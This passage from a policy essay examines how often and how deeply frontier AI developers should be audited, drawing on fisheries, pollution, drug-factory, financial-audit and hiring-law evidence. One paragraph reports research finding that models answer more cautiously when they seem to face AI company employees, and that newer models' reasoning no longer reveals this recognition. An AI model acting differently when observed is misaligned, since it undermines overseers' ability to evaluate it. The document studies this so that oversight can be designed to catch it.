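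Evidence from fisheries enforcement, a very different setting, suggests that the predictability of inspections can matter a great deal. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, an overfished species, every September. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) reports an experiment with the national fisheries service that varied how often inspectors visited fish sellers and how predictable the visits were. The researchers sent mystery shoppers to try to buy hake, so they did not have to rely on what inspectors saw.

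Many sellers kept selling the fish by hiding it, or by displaying it on ice and claiming that it had been caught in August. Predictable visits were ineffective. More frequent visits backfired, apparently because sellers learned the inspectors' routine sooner and got better at evading it. Even after accounting for hidden fish, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak found that sales fell substantially where visits were both unpredictable and less frequent.

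The date of a compliance audit matters less than the date of a market inspection, because an AI developer can't undo a skipped test just before the auditor arrives, and an auditor who reads a year's records isn't limited to what is on display that day. But developers can certainly learn an auditor's routine. If the auditor asks for the same five documents every year, developers will make sure those documents are in order. Randomising the content of an audit may therefore be more useful than randomising its date. An auditor could choose on arrival which releases to trace from first test to launch, which logs to compare with raw results and which engineers to interview. Short unannounced visits would still help auditors check things that are poorly recorded, such as who can actually access the unreleased weights.

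### Random or risk-based targets

Randomness is less helpful for deciding whom to inspect. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, who tested a new way of hiring pollution auditors in Gujarat, also experimented with the regulator's own inspections (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). They doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

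The extra visits did little because they mostly went to the wrong plants. They turned up fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose itself, and the auditing experiment had already shown that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. When the regulator decided where to go, half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to model the regulator's choices. In their simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though it had poor information about which plants were dirty.

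This doesn't contradict the Chilean result, which is about when inspectors arrive, not where they go. But it is a reason not to expect much from a higher audit rate alone. If Illinois doubled the number of audits and its auditors spent the extra time on routine paperwork, the gain might be just as small.

There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a law can require annual audits of all of them. The regulator therefore has less need to choose between companies than one that oversees hundreds of factories. It is more useful to choose where to look inside each company. The quarterly summaries of internal use that both texts require could help with this, for instance by showing that a developer has begun to let a new model change its own code.

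Risk can also determine how soon the next audit comes. The US Environmental Protection Agency classes some plants as "high priority violators". These plants face more frequent inspections, higher fines and explicit deadlines for fixing every outstanding violation, according to *A Sparse Grid Approach* (2024), a statistics paper that uses them as its test case. A frontier developer with the same status might be audited every six months until two audits in a row found nothing serious.

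The interval between audits should depend on how much harm a failure would do as well as how likely it is. *When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities* (2023) compares rules for scheduling inspections of drug factories, where a breakdown can cause a shortage. The best rules schedule inspections earlier when a failure would do more harm. The choice of rule made little difference when failures did little harm, but the advantage of the best rules grew more than proportionally as the harm increased. By that reasoning, auditors should check the controls on a model that could help with a pathogen sooner than those on a model that couldn't.

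A clean audit should postpone the next one by less than people might expect. *A quickest detection problem with false negatives* (2022) works out when to inspect a system if inspections can miss faults. Each clean result lowers the estimated probability of a fault, but not to zero, and lowers it less when inspections miss faults more often. Suppose a regulator puts the chance that a developer is in violation at 20%. If an honest audit with q = 0.5 finds nothing, the chance falls only to 11%. If new violations arise at the rate assumed above, it returns to 20% in two and a half months. After a perfect audit, it would start from zero and take more than five months to reach 20%.

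A risk-based schedule is dangerous when an auditor is compromised, because that auditor can make a developer look safe. If developers with clean reports are audited less often, the one that most needs an audit may get the fewest, and will have an extra reason to hire a lenient auditor. The regulator also gets most of its information on risk from the developer. It should therefore shorten the interval when there is cause for concern, but should not extend it beyond a year for good behaviour.

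### Continuous monitoring and embedded evaluators

Under continuous monitoring, auditors run small checks all the time instead of waiting for a set interval to pass. Brundage and colleagues argue that developers change their systems so often that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions no longer apply. For example, an auditor might write that a filter on dangerous biology questions works for a named version of the model. If the developer then retrained the model, the finding would expire, and the developer could not cite it in a press release about the new version.

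The same paper recommends periodic in-depth audits for things that change slowly, such as governance, and automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as a product's settings and its responses to outside software. The formula for the interval supports this division. If an automated check cost a thousandth as much as a full audit and had the same effect, it would be worth running about 32 times as often, or roughly once a week. But few automated checks would have the same effect. For example, software can confirm every hour that a filter is switched on, but it is harder to determine whether the filter blocks the right things, and repeating the hourly check doesn't test that.

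Another form of continuous auditing is to embed outside evaluators in the company, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed for frontier AI developers on September 12, 2026, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Amodei's main purpose was to let outsiders verify a slowdown in AI development, which a yearly audit could confirm only long after it happened.

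Embedded evaluators would have easier access to a developer's staff than visiting auditors do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, said that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. An embedded evaluator can question the engineer who ran a test, and can notice that a safety team has stopped attending release meetings, which may never appear in a document.

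But the same closeness may compromise evaluators. Chiodo expects those who go for drinks with the staff to find it hard to criticise them, and Lilian Edwards, a retired law professor, foresees "cultural capture". Short and colleagues found a small effect of this kind among auditors who returned to the same factory.

Capture matters especially for an embedded evaluator, who has so many chances to find a violation that the probability of a report approaches 1 − k, where k is the probability that the evaluator is captured and won't report. If k stayed at 0.4, the probability of a report would approach 60%. If daily contact raised k to 0.7, it would approach 30%, the same as for a single annual visit at k = 0.4. An embedded evaluator is therefore much more effective if a regulator appoints the person, someone else pays the salary, and nobody stays at one company for long.

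Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material before publication, though Amodei ruled out redacting a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose. That seems too strong, since a public description of an unfixed security hole could help an attacker, but he has a point if the company alone decides what to redact. Giving a regulator access to the unredacted findings would be a reasonable compromise.

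Finally, the model may not behave normally around its evaluators. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, reported that frontier models respond differently to the same task depending on who appears to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to people they took for AI company employees. According to Krywko, some older models' written reasoning showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it has no sign of being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. An evaluator with continuous access could sample ordinary use and also test for new problems in advance, an advantage over one who visits for a few weeks a year.

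### The pace of releases

Major frontier models come out roughly every 110 days, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), which uses 2024 data from Epoch AI. The pace in 2026 has at times been much faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 ("Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here", 9to5Mac, September 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 ("Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5", Reuters, September 2026). An auditor who began work on the first model would probably not have finished before the second came out.

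Even at the slower pace of one model every 110 days, a developer will release three or four models between annual audits. If each audit examines the newest model on the day, that model will remain the newest for another 55 days on average. For the other 85% of the year, no auditor will have examined the developer's newest model. With six-monthly audits, the figure is still about 70%. Both figures would be higher if the calculations allowed for the time an audit takes.

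No realistic audit schedule can keep up with model releases, but much of what an auditor examines doesn't change with each release. Gomez and colleagues separate three levels of audit by how quickly the findings go out of date. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because users discover new ways around its safeguards and the developer keeps changing the model. Controls on access, logging and security change more slowly, and governance arrangements more slowly still. Their paper is about internal audit, done by a team that reports to the company's own board, but an outside auditor's findings go out of date in the same way.

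This suggests using different intervals for different subjects. The last column below is an untested proposal based on that ranking.

| What the auditor checks | How fast findings go out of date | Possible schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who can stop a release | Slowly | Full audit once a year |
| Security, access controls, logging and incident response | Moderately | The same annual audit, plus one short unannounced visit |
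| Dangerous capabilities and safeguards of a particular model | Quickly | Limited audit at each major release, with automated checks in between |

Under the layered rule proposed earlier, a release would start an event-based audit. This audit need not be large if the annual audit has already established that the company's testing process is sound, because the auditor then only has to check that staff followed the process for the new model.

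### The case for a yearly audit

The supply of auditors is a stronger reason than cost to audit annually rather than every six months, because a covered developer could easily afford a second audit. If each audit takes six person-years of work, as assumed earlier, ten developers need 60 people for annual audits and 120 for six-monthly audits of the same depth. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. If so, doubling the number of audits would worsen shortages of several kinds of specialist at once.

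If the number of auditors is fixed, more frequent audits have to be shallower. Suppose a legislature replaces one thorough audit a year, which finds half of the violations, with two that each take half the effort. Each must find at least 29% of violations for the two together to match the single audit, since 1 − 0.71² is about 0.5. At exactly 29%, a violation lasts about 17 or 18 months on average either way, so the public gains almost nothing from the extra visit. The switch makes sense only if half the effort finds clearly more than 29% of violations. That is likely for simple checks, where most of the value comes from looking at all, but unlikely for anything that requires weeks of reading before the auditor can ask a good question.

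Gomez and colleagues point out that frequent audits also slow down development and safety teams, and audits of models slow them down the most because they can delay a release. A safety team that spends a month preparing for each audit would lose a sixth of its year if audits took place every six months.

A yearly audit also fits the rest of the federal bill. A large developer would have to review its framework at least once a year, so an annual audit would usually cover one version and could inform the next. The Under Secretary would review the minimum rules for frameworks on the same cycle. A quarterly auditor might check the same promises four times before anyone had reconsidered them.

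These are good reasons not to demand a full compliance audit more than once a year. They don't justify leaving a developer with no oversight between full audits, because short visits, automated checks and limited audits at release need far fewer people.

### Letting the auditor set the pace

For very large developers, the FRONTIER Act leaves most of the decision to the IVO. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives requires the IVO to set how often it reports based on the nature, severity and evolution of the risks, subject to the six-month limit and any federal regulations. This is attractive because Congress can't know in 2026 how quickly models will change in 2029, while an IVO already assessing a developer will see a jump in capability soon after the company does.

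The bill also covers findings that go out of date. An IVO would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, that the corrections it recommended are no longer enough, or that something the developer told the government is no longer accurate. The developer would then have seven days to tell the IVO how it is responding, and the IVO would have another seven to give an opinion on that response. The developer would have to file both with the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the report. This is close to the automatically expiring findings that Brundage and colleagues recommend, except that a finding would lapse only when the IVO noticed a problem.

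The weakness is that the IVO's incentives may not match the public's. An IVO on a fixed retainer earns the same for two reports a year as for six, so it has a financial reason to stay at the minimum. If the developer pays for each report, the IVO has a reason to write too many, but also a reason not to annoy a client that dislikes paying for them. A developer choosing between licensed IVOs could ask how often each expects to report and choose the one that reports least. Discretion also brings back a problem from the inspection game, in which an inspector that has found nothing for a while sees less and less reason to look.

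The six-month limit contains the damage, and so does the Under Secretary's power to order an assessment at any time, including after a serious incident or a substantial modification, or to check that a developer has made promised corrections. It would help to require each IVO to publish its planned schedule with reasons and to tell the Under Secretary before reducing it. The regulator could then compare IVOs and question an IVO that did only the minimum while its client released a new model every few weeks.

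## Checking whether the audits work

Suppose that by 2030 every large developer in Illinois has published its audits, and 94% of the audits report no violation. The law may be working well, or the auditors may be missing most violations. The pass rate would be 94% if 6% of audits had a violation to find and auditors caught all of them, if 20% did and auditors caught 30% (the value of p in the running example), or if 60% did and auditors caught one in ten.

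A rising pass rate is just as ambiguous, because developers may have become more careful or may have found more lenient auditors. A regulator needs evidence from outside the audit to tell which.

### What a regulator can measure

The most direct measure of whether audits work is how often back-checks disagree with them, as they frequently did in Gujarat. The team doing the back-check shouldn't know what the original auditors concluded.

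Results bunched just inside a limit are another reason for suspicion. Suppose developers must add safeguards to any model that scores above 60 on a biology test. If 14 models score between 57 and 60 and only two score between 61 and 64, some developers may have repeated the test until they got a low score. But they may also have removed dangerous knowledge from their models until the score fell, which is what the limit is meant to encourage. An auditor can often tell which happened by asking for every test run, including the abandoned ones.

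A serious incident soon after a clean report justifies reopening the audit, though even a careful auditor will miss some problems. Comparing incident rates after clean and critical reports is more informative. If the rates are the same, the auditors are probably not examining what causes incidents. Illinois may have few incidents to compare, since it counts loss of control of a model only if someone is hurt. A regulator would learn more if developers also reported near misses.

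Changing auditors also provides evidence of whether earlier audits worked. If a new auditor finds a security weakness that has existed for four years, the previous auditor either missed it or left it out of its reports. Comparing the average number of findings per auditor is less reliable unless the regulator assigns auditors to developers, because an auditor with few findings may simply have careful clients.

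Finally, a regulator can measure how many faults auditors detect by planting a known number with the developer's consent, such as a logged score that doesn't match the raw results. If auditors report 12 out of 20, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%. The faults should be in records or test copies, never in live safeguards, and very few people at the developer should know about them, since a developer that likes its auditor could warn it. The law would also need to exempt planted records from any ban on false statements. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so the estimate probably overstates how many real faults auditors detect.

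### A worked estimate from back-checks

The numbers in this example are invented.

1. The regulator draws 100 promises at random from everything the auditors checked, whether they passed it or not, and sends a second team to check them again.
2. The second team finds 20 broken promises. The first auditors had reported six of these and passed the other 14, so there are 14 disagreements.
3. The estimated share of violations missed is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%. The auditors reported the other 30%.
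4. Twenty violations is a small sample. The exact 95% interval for 14 out of 20 runs from 46% to 88%.

If every violation falls within the scope of an audit, the chance of being caught is therefore between 12% and 54%. Even with 100 back-checks, the penalty needed to deter a $20 million gain could be anywhere from $37 million to $168 million.

The estimate is still about right if the second team misses some violations at random, but it is too low if both teams miss the same ones. Suppose another 20 broken promises left no trace in the records and neither team found them. The auditors would then have missed 34 out of 40, or 85%. The second team can also be wrong, so someone needs to review each disagreement before counting it as a missed violation.

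The interval also assumes that the violations are unrelated. If 12 of the 14 disagreements came from one auditor at one developer, the regulator would have learned a lot about that auditor but very little about the other auditors.

### Five or six developers are too few

Frontier AI has so few developers that back-checks would take years to show whether the audits are reliable. Suppose six developers each have one audit a year, and the regulator back-checks all six and finds nothing that the auditors missed. At the usual 95% confidence level, auditors could still be missing something in up to 39% of audits. With five developers, the figure is 45%. To bring it below 5%, the regulator would need 59 back-checks in a row without a disagreement, which would take almost ten years at six a year.

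Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. If three of six developers broke a rule one year and only one did the next, the drop could be due to chance rather than a new penalty. If the four violations had fallen at random among the 12 audits, the second year would have had one or none of them 27% of the time.

Regulators can learn more from a small industry by counting individual promises instead of companies, combining several years of results and sharing findings with other governments. They should also investigate why each disagreement happened. A single case in which an auditor saw a violation and left it out of the report is worth acting on, even if the sample is too small to estimate precisely how often this happens.

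### US financial audits

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created by the 2002 reform of US company auditing, inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Firms with at least 100 such clients are inspected every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm didn't have enough evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest figures for the six largest firms.

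| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

For the first four firms together, the rate fell from 26% to 20% and then to 8%. It had been 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), so it has risen and fallen sharply within a few years.

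CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) asks whether the audits improved or the inspectors became more lenient. It puts the odds that chance explains the latest fall in findings at 1 in 14,000, a figure calculated by an AI model and checked by the author. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The dates on the reports for the four largest firms also span nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. The author suspects that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, but admits this is speculation. Outsiders can't check because the law keeps firms' responses to draft reports secret.

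The way inspectors choose audits makes the trend harder to judge. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) says that inspectors picked 48 of Deloitte's 64 audits for their risk, 12 at random and four for a project on emerging topics. It warns that the sample isn't representative and that results aren't necessarily comparable from year to year. All three deficient audits were among those picked for risk. None of the 12 random ones was deficient, but with so few, the true deficiency rate could still be as high as 22%. A larger random sample, drawn the same way every year, would be the best way to follow the trend.

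Inspectors see only the auditor's records and what the audited company has published, and have no direct access to the company's managers or books. They can find that an auditor's opinion lacked support, but often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, points out that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six firms led to a restatement (a correction of the published accounts). This could mean that most deficiencies did little harm, or that nobody looked hard enough to find the errors.

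The board publishes its findings on individual audits, but it can't publish criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. It also took 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The board imposed 98% of the penalties before its chair resigned in July, according to Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (2026). The drop makes it harder to credit penalties for the improvement, though firms may have been responding to earlier ones.

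Audits of brokerage firms, which the board inspects separately, look much worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% in 2024. A legal duty to have an audit doesn't guarantee a good one, even in a profession with detailed standards and decades of practice.

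### Large platforms in the EU

The law firm Cooley compares the Illinois audit duty with the EU Digital Services Act's audit duty for very large platforms and search engines. Under Article 37 of that act, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is either of the last two, the platform has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them. Article 42 lets the platform remove confidential material from the published report, but it must send the complete version to the European Commission and its national regulator.

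The Commission can therefore see much more than Illinois officials will, but how much it relies on the audits is less clear. In December 2025 it announced its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, but it had opened that investigation two years earlier, before platforms had published any audits. No published study appears to compare the auditors' opinions with the Commission's own findings, so the share of violations these audits miss is unknown.

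### New York City's hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool advances 50 out of 100 men and 40 out of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

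The early audit reports looked good, but few employers had published one. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96% of the impact ratios in the 13 audit reports examined by *Null Compliance* (2024) were above 0.8. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found only 14 audit reports. The researchers suspected that employers were publishing favourable audits and withholding bad ones, perhaps because their lawyers thought that breaking the law was less risky than publishing evidence of discrimination. An AI developer in Illinois could reason the same way, since the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, both for failing to publish an audit report and for any violation the report might reveal.

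Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found less favourable results. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, and 83% lacked information on some applicants' race or sex. Including those applicants could have pushed 70% of the ratios below 0.8 in the worst case, and 28% if they resembled the applicants with known details. Some auditors had used randomly generated scores instead of real applicants' results. One auditor awarded passes for meeting various standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed anyone.

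The city had no public collection of these audits, and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. The researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the audits. As of November 2024, they knew of no enforcement action.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforces its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. If all 17 were real and included the agency's one, the agency caught about 6% of them. The Comptroller also tested the city's hotline with calls that work much like planted faults, and 75% of them never reached the right agency.

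The agency had a workbook for these reviews and access to the city's technology specialists but had used neither, so staff could have found more without new powers. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 it had more money and staff and an early focus on automated decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026).

### What Illinois could check

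Illinois will start with one advantage over New York City, because developers must send their redacted reports to the state. Each report must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the audit's methods and the information they reviewed. If the developer does not redact these parts, anyone can check whether the same people return every year, whether they interviewed staff, and whether the same deviation keeps appearing. Readers can also compare the report with the developer's framework and with its reports on new models.

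The public and the Attorney General mostly can't check whether the auditor was right. A developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, but only as far as those same concerns allow. A redacted report could show that the developer skipped a test but not which one. Readers then couldn't tell a minor lapse from a failure to test whether a model helps with pathogens.

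SB 315 allows restrictions on copying, keeping or removing material, so the auditor may have no file for anyone to inspect. The act exempts auditors' working papers from public records requests if the state obtains them, but its audit provisions don't require auditors to create or hand over any. A sealed copy kept on the developer's premises, which the regulator could open, would protect secrets and still allow a later check.

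To repeat an audit properly, a regulator needs:

- the unredacted report and the auditor's working papers;
- the original test results, including abandoned runs, stored so that later changes are visible;
- the exact model version, test questions and settings, so that a second team can run the test again;
- the right to interview employees without their managers present;
- a secure place to work, and staff or contractors with no ties to the first auditor.

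Even with all of this, results will vary. Suppose an auditor accepts a recorded score of 58% on a 200-question biology test, and a second team gets 62% on a fresh set of 200 similar questions. The scores fall on either side of the developer's 60% limit, but each has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a four-point gap is unremarkable. With 2,000 questions each, the margin would be about 2 points and the gap would need an explanation. Regulators should agree on how large a gap they will tolerate before the back-checks begin.

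Lawyers may also limit access. Cooley advises developers preparing for an Illinois audit to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. A law could keep test results and release decisions open to the auditor and regulator even if a lawyer received a copy.

Employees are another source of evidence. SB 315 protects safety staff who report violations and lets them use the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline. Given New York City's experience, some test calls to the hotline would be sensible. From January 2029, the state agency must also publish a yearly report on safety incidents and recommend changes to the act. The report could include the number of back-checks and disagreements, though Illinois would first need the power to do back-checks.

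The table suggests where to look first when something seems wrong. Most of these signs have more than one possible cause, so a regulator should investigate before changing the rules.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Setting to change |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's notes mention a violation that its report leaves out | Compromised auditor | Auditor: have the regulator assign and pay it |
| Auditors miss many planted faults | Weak methods or too little time | Auditor: set minimum standards for skills and work |
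| Back-checks find violations in areas the auditor never examined | Narrow audit | Scope: add those areas and choose some at random |
| Scores cluster just inside a limit | Repeated or selective testing | Scope: require records of every test run |
| Auditors report the same violation year after year | Breaking the rule still pays | Penalty: raise it, or use the existing one |
| Violations begin soon after an audit and last for months | Long or predictable gaps | Interval: add short unannounced visits |
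| An incident involves a model that no auditor has examined | Audit duty starts too late | Trigger: include extensive internal use |
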